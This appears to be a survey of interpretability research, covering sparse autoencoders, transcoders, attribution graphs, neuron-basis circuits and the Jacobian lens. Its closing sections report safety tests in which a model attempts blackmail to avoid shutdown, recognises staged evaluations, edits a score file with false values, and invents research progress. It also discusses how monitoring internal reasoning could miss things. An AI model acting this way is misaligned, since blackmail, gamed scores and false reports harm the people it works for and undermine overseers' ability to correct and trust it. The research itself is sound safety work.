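The reconstruction is 2 × (0.8, 0.6, 0) + 1 × (0, 0, 1) = (1.6, 1.2, 1.0), which leaves a remainder of (0.7, −0.1, 0.5). The squared length of the remainder is 0.75, compared with 8.75 for the activation, so the description "Japan, strongly, and money" leaves about 9% unexplained. The offset lowered the strengths of Japan and money by 0.5 each, which accounts for (0.4, 0.3, 0.5) of the remainder. The rest, (0.3, −0.4, 0), comes from travel, which was too weak to pass the threshold. With a real autoencoder, we can't divide up the remainder this way, because some of it may belong to concepts for which the autoencoder has no feature.

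Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with up to 131,072 features on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons. In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, using autoencoders with up to 34 million features.

In 2024, the part of the activations that reconstructions left out mattered a great deal. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that replacing the activations at one layer with their reconstructions usually made a model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a circuit can require replacements at several layers, and the damage may add up.

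### What a feature's label is worth

An autoencoder produces numbered features without names. A person, or more often another language model, labels each one by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. Liu and Deng (2026) object in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that such labels are correlational, since they describe when a feature is active but not what changes if it is suppressed.

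Liu and Deng's alternative uses the model's weights to calculate which vocabulary items a feature's direction promotes, then checks whether the top ten belong together, as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled" do. On average, only about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models passed, though the exact share depends on the thresholds they chose. Removing a feature that passed typically changed the score of its main token by 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model, whereas removing a comparable feature that failed changed it by 0.02 to 0.13. A feature that fails may still have a specific effect, such as changing which tokens later layers attend to, but a label based on the texts that activate it is unlikely to describe that effect.

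The number of labels also makes it harder to monitor a model. Anthropic reported in 2026 that even short transcripts can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of which concern syntax or word choice. It has experimented with averaging the residual stream over a turn of conversation before applying the autoencoder, which shortens the list but no longer shows where in the turn each feature was active. A probe trained on labelled examples is often better for detecting a property known in advance.

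### Features that change from one training run to the next

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting points. In several models, the most important features were less likely than others to reappear in a second run. They ranked importance by how much the model's predictions worsened when they removed a feature. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no close match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. If features are real parts of the network, both runs should find the same ones, and the most important features should be the most reliable.

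The cause is a few extremely large values, called massive activations, that many transformers produce at certain tokens. Because of them, 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models studied lies along a single direction. An autoencoder has to reconstruct the activation along that direction, and many sets of features can do this. Suppose the activation contains (10, 0). One feature along (1, 0) with strength 10 reproduces it. Two features along (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) with strength 6.25 each also reproduce it, because their sideways parts cancel. Training a TopK autoencoder doesn't favor the first solution as long as both fit within the limit of active features, so each run learns a different set. Removing one of the two tilted features leaves (5, −3.75). The network never produces that sideways error by itself, and the error can greatly harm its performance, so the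 features rank as highly important because of how the autoencoder arranged them.

The same direction also inflates variance explained, the usual measure of an autoencoder's quality. One autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance in the activations. But about 99.9% of the variance lay along the dominant direction, and the autoencoder failed to explain a third of the rest.

Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 features that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The older penalty on feature strengths also helps, because it favours the single feature, with a total strength of 10, over the tilted pair above, with a total of 12.5. Neither remedy makes the whole dictionary stable. Even with the dominant direction removed, only 44–68% of all features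 recurred in another run, so a large share of any feature list still depends on the random start.

A stable feature can also come from a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) recalls a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. They found "activity" related to social emotions because they had not corrected for the number of statistical tests. Similarly, sparse autoencoders, probes and other interpretability methods have produced plausible explanations of networks whose weights were still random. Running the same analysis on a random network is therefore as useful a control for features as for algorithms.

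### Joining features into an attribution graph

A list of active features does not show which of them caused which. A bank of neurons, called an MLP, sits between the features at one layer and those at the next. Each neuron responds non-linearly, so its response to one input depends on everything else in the vector. This makes it hard to say how much an earlier feature contributed to a later one.

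*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder reconstructs its own input, whereas a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Researchers can therefore replace the MLP with the transcoder. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) extends the idea to a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to the MLP outputs of their own layer and several later layers. A model whose MLPs have been replaced in this way is called a replacement model.

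To explain one output, researchers run the original model on the prompt and record where its attention operations looked. They then hold this attention pattern fixed in the replacement model, so that the influence of one feature on another becomes a simple product:

influence = strength of the earlier feature × (direction it writes · direction the later feature reads)

An attribution graph shows the active features as nodes and their influences on one another as arrows, from the tokens of the prompt to the predicted next token. Researchers delete the weak arrows and group similar features by hand. Because the attention pattern is fixed, the graph doesn't show why the model attended to one word and not another.

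The transcoder's predictions are imperfect, so the graph also needs error terms, which are the differences between what the MLPs actually produced and what the transcoder predicted. Suppose a feature that promotes "yen" receives a total input of 6, with 3 from a Japan feature, 2 from a money feature and 1 from error terms. One sixth of the input is then unexplained. An error term can have arrows leading out of it but none leading in, because nobody knows how the missing part was computed. Adding the error terms back makes the replacement model reproduce the original model's output exactly on that prompt. This match is guaranteed, so it isn't evidence that the graph is right. The researchers therefore test the graph by suppressing or strengthening features in the original model and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

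Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) and found the graphs informative enough for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. The published cases come from that quarter. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of the work, reports that understanding a single graph took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of a few dozen words.

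### How a model added 36 and 59

One of the successful cases was the sum 36 + 59. Schoolchildren learn to add the last digits, write down the 5 of 15, carry the 1, and then add the tens. The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku showed two routes running in parallel:

- One route estimated the size of the answer from the approximate sizes of the two numbers, and arrived somewhere near 92.
- The other route used only the last digits. A feature that responds to a number ending in 6 together with a number ending in 9 promoted answers ending in 5.

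The first route only places the sum near 92, and the second gives only its last digit, 5. Together they give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5. The last-digit feature was also active outside written sums, in text where the model had to work out a journal's year of publication from its volume number.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method, including the carried 1. The model probably learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, and learned to do addition separately, by predicting the right number. Nothing in training forced its explanation to match its method. The mismatch is more worrying than an omission in a chain of thought, because the explanation was fluent and mathematically correct but described a procedure that the graph doesn't show.

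The evidence against a carry step is stronger than a single graph could provide, though it comes from different models. Sutter and colleagues ran ablation experiments without a replacement model, and the results suggested that Llama 3.1 8B hardly depends on the supposed carry variable.

### A replacement with the right output and the wrong mechanism

The addition graph describes how the replacement model computes the answer, and it describes Claude only if Claude computes the answer in the same way. Olah (2025) observes in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that researchers took on this extra assumption almost without noticing when they moved from autoencoders to transcoders. Unlike an autoencoder, which describes what an activation contains, a transcoder describes how a layer computes its output, and two different procedures can give the same output.

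Olah's example is a layer that computes the absolute value of each entry in its input, using two neurons per entry:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Trained on random inputs, a transcoder finds exactly these neurons. Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear repeatedly, in about 5% of the training data. The transcoder now learned an additional feature that is active for p and writes p as its output:

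p × ReLU(λ(p · x) − b)

The layer processes p like any other input, but the transcoder treats it specially because sparsity favours using the new feature alone over the three active features needed to describe p correctly. With λ = 1 and b = 2, and ignoring the other features, the new feature gives the correct output (1, 1, 1) for the first three entries of p. But if the first entry falls to 0.5, the layer returns (0.5, 1, 1) and the feature returns (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Someone reading the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the second output depends on the first input, and would mispredict the layer's behaviour when the input changed.

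One possible repair is to train the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian, a table of how much each output would change if each input changed slightly. In this example the two Jacobians differ sharply. When Olah added a penalty on the difference, which can be estimated with little compute using random vectors, the spurious feature disappeared, although some others became slightly distorted. It is unclear how well this would work on a language model. A transcoder can get around the penalty by learning features with large weights that are barely active, and the Jacobian of a network in superposition probably contains noise that the transcoder should not copy. Olah calls the note very preliminary.

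Cross-layer transcoders can misrepresent a network in more ways, because their features can skip layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tested them on a small network of logical operations whose true circuit was known. The transcoders represented multi-step circuits as sums of one-step circuits, which matched the network's behaviour but hid the intermediate steps. In the Kyoto example, such an error would produce a graph in which "Kyoto" promotes "yen" directly, even though the model had first identified the country. Omitting an intermediate step is an especially serious error when the graph is used to look for hidden reasoning.

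### The return to neurons

Describing a network by its neurons requires no replacement model and leaves no reconstruction error. In 2026, several groups argued that neurons are interpretable, which would avoid much of the trouble with replacement models.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B choose "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice, kept the top ones, and set all others to their average values. Two scores measure the result:

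faithfulness = (effect with only the circuit − effect with nothing) ÷ (effect with the whole model − effect with nothing)

completeness = (effect with everything except the circuit − effect with nothing) ÷ (effect with the whole model − effect with nothing)

The effect is the gap between the scores of the right and wrong verb forms. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it is sufficient to produce the behaviour, and a completeness of 0, because the behaviour disappears without it. A circuit of about 200 neurons came close to both values.

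Earlier studies had found that circuits made of neurons were far larger than circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues attribute this to two choices in those studies. The first was to treat the entries of the MLP's output as neurons. Those entries, like the entries of the residual stream, have no special status, but the neurons' activations do because the non-linear step acts on each of them separately. Using the activations instead made circuits about 100 times smaller. The second choice was how to estimate each neuron's effect, and a better method closed the remaining gap to sparse autoencoders.

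The team also repeated one of Anthropic's best-known cases, in which a model must name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small groups of neurons in Llama mapped the city to its state, and steering them changed the answer. It is reassuring that this intermediate step appears without a transcoder, because transcoders can hide or invent such steps. However, subject-verb agreement in short template sentences is a very easy test.

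The broadest claim comes from *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". He reports that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. By contrast, the median neuron in a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

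Cammarata, who worked on the original GoogLeNet research, argues that the field misread its early evidence, because the messy neurons in that network's last layer came from flaws in its design. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99% to 100% of them became easy to interpret. Much of what still looks like an arbitrary mixture developed gradually. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata concedes that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and what one considers a single function.

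*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLPs, the "experts". Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of neurons, and another model used these to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text. Random text is a lenient comparison because most passages contain nothing resembling the concept described. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description, which undid 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing the neuron.

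A neuron can activate on unrelated texts and still add only one concept to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore examined what neurons add. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description based on the texts that activate this neuron doesn't mention "John". In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that steering a model with neurons works about as well as steering it with trained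 methods.

These studies give good evidence that most individual neurons can be labelled, but less evidence about how many labels an explanation would need. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many of its strongest neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also grew with model size in the other three families of dense (not mixture-of-experts) models, though only 1.4-fold in one of them.

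inneratom-ai also points out that Goodfire left one expert untouched, the one that processes every token. Counting it, the Qwen model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, not 7.8%. The 90% claim itself is still waiting for an outside test.

200 neurons can account for the choice between "is" and "are", but a full account of what goes into one token could run to hundreds of thousands of entries. This makes neurons much more useful for explaining a particular behaviour than for confirming that nothing else is going on. testingthewaters (2026) adds in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that interpretability was meant to explain unexpected behaviour in new situations, so it matters which texts the evidence comes from.

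### Decomposing the weights

Neurons, features and transcoders all describe activations, but the computation itself is in the weights. Reading circuits directly from the weights is difficult if features share directions, because the weights will then also connect unrelated features. Anthropic showed in 2026 that a trained transformer contains such accidental connections, and that helpful and harmful connections occur at every size. Selecting the largest connections can therefore miss a working circuit and pick out accidental connections instead.

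Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describe Goodfire's attempt to sort the weights by what they do. Their method splits each grid of weights, W, into many simple pieces plus a leftover, Δ. Applied to an activation x, the pieces add up like this:

Wx = (v₁ · x)u₁ + (v₂ · x)u₂ + … + Δx

Each piece, or subcomponent, reads along one direction, v, and writes along another, u. There can be more subcomponents than the grid has rows or columns, so the method can handle features in superposition. The subcomponents and the leftover always add up to the original weights.

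A matrix can be split into subcomponents in countless ways, and the training procedure searches for a split in which only a few are necessary for each input. A second network estimates the causal importance, g, of every subcomponent at every token. A subcomponent with a g of 0 should be removable without changing the model's output, while one with a g of 1 is necessary. Training lowers these values while preserving the output.

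Most importantly, unneeded subcomponents must be removable in any combination, including partial removal. Suppose two of them contribute 5 and −5 to the same quantity. Removing both changes nothing, so both could seem irrelevant in a simple test, but removing only one changes the quantity by 5. There are too many combinations to try them all, so earlier versions of the method tried random ones. The new version, called adversarial parameter decomposition or VPD, searches for the combination that damages the output most and trains against it. This comes closer than most methods to providing the evidence causal abstraction requires that the omitted parts make no difference.

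Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Under standard training, VPD gave a better trade-off than transcoders between using few active parts and keeping the output accurate, and its parts were about as easy to interpret. It also showed less feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary breaks one concept into several narrower ones. Unlike transcoders, VPD also works on attention layers, where the researchers found computations spread over several of a layer's parallel units.

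Subcomponents are appealing for design because they are pieces of the model's actual weights, so a developer can edit them directly. To demonstrate this, the researchers rewrote the part of the model that predicts emoticons and got the change they expected. No one has yet shown that the method works on models close to commercial size, and it relies on the second network's estimates of which parts matter on a given input.

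VPD found fewer active subcomponents in the MLPs than there are neurons, whereas one would expect more if the neurons held extra features in superposition. Linsefors (2026), who helped develop the method, cites this in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* as one reason to think that superposition occurs in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Linsefors also argues that the residual stream needs compression much more, and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If that is right, neurons are a sensible unit for describing what an MLP does, but the vectors that pass between layers still need another kind of description.

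## Reading activations as single words with the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens describes an activation with a list of words, ranked by how strongly the activation disposes the model to produce them, now or later in the text. For the sentence about Kyoto's currency, "Japan" might top the list, although it appears in neither the text nor the answer. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They argue that the concepts it finds form a small workspace that language models use for reasoning they do not write down.

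### From an activation to a list of words

An older method, the logit lens, takes an activation h from a middle layer and applies the unembedding matrix W, the grid of weights that normally turns the final vector into a score for every token, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

logit lens = softmax(W · norm(h))

Here norm rescales the vector, as the network does before unembedding, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens works well in late layers, where the residual stream already resembles the final vector. Earlier layers may represent a concept along a different direction from the one the unembedding reads. Suppose activations have two entries, and the unembedding reads "spider" from the first and "eight" from the second. If a middle layer stores "spider" in the second entry and later layers move it to the first, the logit lens misreads the middle layer's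 activation (0, 2) as "eight".

The Jacobian lens corrects for what the later layers usually do to a vector. Gurnee and colleagues calculate the correction, J, separately for each layer:

1. They run the model on a prompt and record the activation at every position.
2. They calculate the Jacobian, the table of how much a slight change in each entry of the activation would change each entry of the final vector. They do this for the final vector at the same position and at all later ones, because an activation can influence words that the model writes much later.
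3. They average the tables over all positions, and then over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text similar to the model's training data.

As a formula, with t′ standing for t or any later position,

J = average of ∂(final vector at t′) / ∂(activation at t)

Jacobian lens = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

In the two-entry example, J swaps the entries, so (0, 2) becomes (2, 0) and the lens correctly outputs "spider". If the later layers changed nothing on average, the two lenses would be identical.

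The averaging separates what a concept makes the model say in general from what it makes the model say in one context. Suppose that strengthening the "spider" direction slightly had these effects on the scores of later words:

| The prompt asks for | "spider" | "eight" | "web" |
|---|---|---|---|
| the animal's name | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| its number of legs | +1 | +3 | 0 |
| what it spins | +1 | 0 | +3 |
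| Average | +1.7 | +1 | +1 |

Someone who looked only at the second prompt would label the direction "eight". The average gives "spider", the one word that the direction promotes in every context, and more varied prompts would widen the gap between "spider" and "eight". The method doesn't need a thousand prompts, since the lens outperformed the older ones with only 10 and adding more brought modest gains. Once J is computed, reading an activation takes one matrix multiplication per layer.

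Anthropic published invited comments on the work from outside experts as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). In his comments, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, attributes most of the measured advantage over the logit lens to the later positions in step 2. For example, after the name "Michael Jordan", "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word but quite likely to appear later, so a lens based only on the next word can easily miss it.

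Gurnee and colleagues compared the methods on six kinds of prompt in which the model has to work out a known concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens showed the concept more reliably than the logit lens on all six, though only modestly so on two. In one prompt, the model had to identify Mars before it could answer "red". From earlier to later layers, the Jacobian lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but it produced only fragments in layers before about 58% of the network's depth.

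A third method, the tuned lens, trains a map for each layer to predict the model's output. It showed "red" from 38% of the model's depth onwards and mostly did not show the intermediate step, Mars. The tuned lens predicts the next token best of the three and the Jacobian lens worst. Nanda explains that a trained predictor picks up everything that usually accompanies a concept, including conclusions the model has not yet computed. The Jacobian measures only the effect of a tiny change, which is too small to trigger further reasoning.

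### The J-space

The lens gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer, the matching row of W · J. These directions are the lens vectors. A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has entries, so lens vectors can be combined to produce practically any activation, and it would mean little to say that an activation consists of them. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit how many may take part. They define the J-space as all vectors of the form

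c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₖvₖ, with no c below zero

where the v's are any k lens vectors and k is usually at most 25. In a plane with three lens vectors and k = 1, the J-space is three rays from the origin, and nearly every point lies off it. The J-space component of an activation is the nearest point in the J-space, and the remainder is whatever is left.

The limit of 25 comes from measurements in the middle layers, where a typical activation contains about 25 lens vectors that improve its reconstruction more than random directions would. Together these vectors account for less than 10% of the variance. The readouts are meaningful between about 38% and 92% of the network's depth. Earlier readouts are mostly noise, and later ones show the next token.

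Twenty-five lens vectors can represent fewer than 25 separate thoughts, because related words tend to appear together. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present in the readouts at any time, and one or two at any single layer. When it read a list of 80 animals, nearly all of them were present after it had read the first few. The word "shark" alone brought up "whale" and "submarine". Anyone who checks readouts for signs of misbehaviour should allow for the possibility that a word is there only as part of a broader topic.

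### Swapping one concept for another

A readout shows what an activation encodes, and only an intervention can show whether the model uses it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and the model answered "8". They then exchanged the strengths of "spider" and "ant" in the activations at every position:

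new activation = h + (a − s) × v_spider + (s − a) × v_ant

Here s and a are the strengths of the two lens vectors in h. The part of h at right angles to both vectors stays the same. The answer changed to "6".

On 50 two-step prompts like this, with a randomly chosen replacement from the same category, the swap made the matching answer the model's first choice in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Some of the alignment searches described earlier had higher rates, but these are harder to achieve by accident because the lens vectors come from general text and were not fitted to these questions. An alignment search adjusts its directions until the swaps succeed, which is how Sutter and colleagues obtained a false "carry" variable.

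Swapping intermediate concepts, such as "spider" for "ant", took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping answers, such as "8" for "6". This suggests that the model represents the animal first and works out the number of legs from it. If the vector for "spider" contained some of "8", so that swapping it changed the answer directly, both kinds of swap should work at the same depth.

Another experiment tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. The researchers first found a direction for each intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging activations from prompts that imply the concept in different ways. They split each direction into its J-space component, which typically held 10–15% of the variance, and the remainder. Over 90 prompts, swapping only the J-space component changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases, compared with 28%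 for swapping only the remainder. The rate for the remainder fell to 6% when they also held the concept's J-space strengths at their original values. A small part of the representation therefore accounts for most of its effect on the answer.

If the model keeps one shared representation of a country, the same swap should change its answers to many questions about that country. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese, the continent to Asia and the currency to the yuan. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) argues that a single edit could have changed only one of these answers if each relied on a separate representation of the country.

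Across countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded at normal strength and 101 at double strength. Countries were the most successful category, with 42 of 48 swaps succeeding at normal strength, compared with none of 48 for numbers. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them along directions that don't match the lens vectors for number words.

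### When a readable concept is not in use

The clearest evidence that the model uses the J-space for some tasks and not others comes from short passages in Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 several questions about each passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model processed the question. The model then answered "French" when asked for the language, and gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still detect an inserted French sentence. The pattern was similar across eight passages.

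"Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often in all of these tasks. A person could not have told from the readouts that the word affected the choice of author but not the continuation. The distinction between encoding and using therefore applies even to a single word within a single model.

One weakness of the experiment is that the swap did not change the passage, so the model could have taken the language from the passage when continuing it. A related test avoids this problem. Language models keep track of how many characters a line contains so that they can break lines at the right width. When Sonnet 4.5 was only continuing a text, no numbers appeared in the readouts, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties at every position did not move the line break. When the researchers asked for the number of characters, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the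 answer from 46 to 65. The model had therefore been using the count to break lines in a form that the lens did not show.

Arithmetic falls in between. For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the readouts of Opus 4.5 showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers. In Sonnet 4.5, replacing 21 with 63 made the model answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Replacing 42 with 63 gave 70, which is 63 + 7. The effect of 63 depended on which step's result it replaced, as expected if the model carries out the steps in order. Swapping the 4 or the 17 had practically no effect, so the model apparently does the first addition outside the J-space, where the lens misses it.

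### Replication on an open model

Nanda and two junior researchers repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, using a lens averaged over 25 prompts. The results varied:

- Swaps changed which item the model said it had thought of, but the effect was weak.
- The tests on multilingual prompts and on misspelled words worked.
- In two-step factual questions, swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer directly always worked better.
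- The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed.

Nanda suspects that the factual questions were too easy. The vector for "Paris" may be little more than the vector for "France" plus a general direction for capitals, in which case replacing "France" also replaces "Paris" and no second step is necessary. The failures on poetry and arithmetic could come from mistakes in the replication or from a weaker model. Nanda considers the core claims replicated and Anthropic's evidence for some kind of working memory overwhelming. The Qwen results show that the lens finds meaningful words in another developer's model, but they are much weaker evidence than the Claude experiments that these words are steps in a chain of reasoning.

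Qwen's vocabulary contains single Chinese tokens for whole phrases. The team also found that the lens showed a few of these, meaning roughly "what does this mean", at the end of ambiguous sentences. Steering against them made the model less likely to recognise a pun, such as a user's remark that a boiled egg in the morning is hard to beat. Nanda calls the finding preliminary. If it holds up, the lens can sometimes show which operation a model is about to perform, as well as the concepts it is working with.

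### What a model can do without its J-space

To see what depends on the J-space as a whole, Gurnee and colleagues ablated the ten strongest lens vectors at every position across a range of layers. They spared words that the model was about to write, because removing those would simply have stopped it from answering. On ordinary text, the model's predictions changed far less than on two-step questions, where accuracy fell almost to zero under the heaviest ablation. Other tasks divided into two groups:

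| Nearly unaffected | Worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| multiple-choice knowledge questions | trivia questions without answer options |
| finding an answer in a given passage | summarising |
| judging whether a text is positive or negative | completing analogies |
| judging whether a sentence is grammatical | translating |
| picking the odd one out | writing sonnets and decoding a simple cipher |

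Gurnee and colleagues describe the first group as automatic and the second as flexible. Most people would not have predicted this division, since knowledge questions appear on both sides. The researchers suggest that independence from the J-space could itself define "automatic" for language models, but that would make it trivially true that automatic tasks bypass the J-space. Monitoring requires a way to tell in advance which group a new task belongs to, and the researchers acknowledge that they do not have one.

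The ablation reduced performance on mathematics problems much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, presumably because the written steps served the same function as the J-space. The lens therefore complements reading a model's chain of thought. Nanda expects larger models to do more of their reasoning between tokens, where reading the text cannot reveal it.

### Is it a global workspace?

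According to global workspace theory, a neuroscientific theory of consciousness, the brain consists of specialised processes that run in parallel without awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a limited-capacity space that all the processes can read from. Gurnee and colleagues claim that the J-space plays a similar role in a language model, but they take no position on whether models have experiences.

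Besides the swaps, the evidence includes how the network is wired. In the middle layers, the MLPs amplify lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, and a small set of attention units specialises in copying J-space content from one position to another. When the researchers switched off these units, the model's rate of reporting a concept they had injected into its activations fell from 54% to 9%.

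Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory in its modern form, call the discovery a landmark in consciousness research. Commenting on an early draft, they noted that it lacked evidence of "ignition", the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues then fed the model blends of two country names in varying proportions. The activations reflected the blend in the early layers, but from about 38% of the way through the layers, they settled close to one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache still see large differences between the model and the brain, whose workspace depends on continuing loops of activity that a transformer lacks within a single pass.

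Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, are more cautious. Butlin and colleagues separate three claims of increasing strength:

1. Some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning in a way that others are not.
2. These representations form a single stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects.
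3. The stream has the full structure that the theory describes, including separate modules that all receive its contents.

They find strong evidence for the first claim but only suggestive evidence for the second. Their main objection is that the lens selects vectors for their influence on the model's future output, and such vectors may well have a wide influence inside the network too, even if each acts by a different route. The paper also doesn't explain how information gets into the J-space. Such an explanation would be the best evidence that one mechanism governs it.

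The difference matters for safety as well as for philosophy. If all flexible reasoning had to pass through one narrow channel, a monitor on that channel would miss little of it. If the network instead has only a set of unusually accessible concepts, a monitor on those concepts could miss much of the reasoning. The experiments so far support the second possibility much better than the first.

### What the lens found in safety tests

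Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to a test in which Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant. It learns from the emails that an executive is having an affair and intends to shut the model down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the readouts contained "leverage" at the emails about the affair and "threat" and "survival" at the shutdown notice. They also contained "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, which suggested that the model represented the situation as staged.

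To find out whether this affected its behaviour, the researchers ablated the lens vectors of "fake", "fictional", "scenario" and other words that signal a test. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each:

| | Model states that it is a test | Model attempts blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 71% of runs | 0 of 180 |
| With ablation | 3% of runs | 13 of 180 (7%) |

In most of the ablated runs, the model still refused, on the grounds that blackmail is wrong, so its good behaviour did not depend entirely on recognising the test. But a developer who saw only the first row would have underestimated the risk.

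Nanda doubts that the effect is purely internal. Ablating "fake" also makes the model less likely to write "fake", and the model may behave differently simply because it has not written in its reasoning that the scenario is a test. The first row provides some evidence that this does not explain the whole effect. In about 52 of the unablated runs, the model did not mention a test, and it did not attempt blackmail in any of them. If not mentioning a test were enough to cause blackmail 7% of the time, there would be only about a 2% chance of seeing no attempts in 52 runs, assuming that the runs are independent. Nanda also expects that some of the effect is real.

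A sparse autoencoder feature gives some further support. The texts that activated it most were technical, such as a passage about neutron capture, so a label based on them might have been "scientific writing". The lens gave "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious" for the feature's direction. With the feature suppressed, the model said it was being tested in 10 of 50 blackmail runs, down from 28 of 50.

Anthropic also used the lens in audits before releasing its models. In one, it asked Opus 4.6 to improve a system's performance score, and the model edited the score file directly. The lens showed "realistic" in the sentence where the model decided on the edit and "manipulation" as it typed the false values. Gurnee and colleagues think that "realistic" probably reflects an intention to make the numbers look plausible. The transcript already showed the edit, so the lens added only evidence of intent.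 That evidence is weak because "manipulation" is also an ordinary word for processing data, and no one intervened on either concept to test what it did.

The lens was more informative about Opus 4.5, which had received invented search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model did not mention these results in its reply and made up some research progress. Readouts from inside the search results included "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model treated them as a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate it through text it retrieves. Nanda had not thought of this explanation and counts the case as strong evidence that the lens can suggest hypotheses, but expects it to be less useful for confirming them and to produce many false alarms.

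### Models trained to misbehave

Nobody knows for certain what the lens should find in a real model, so Gurnee and colleagues also tested it on models that other researchers had trained to misbehave.

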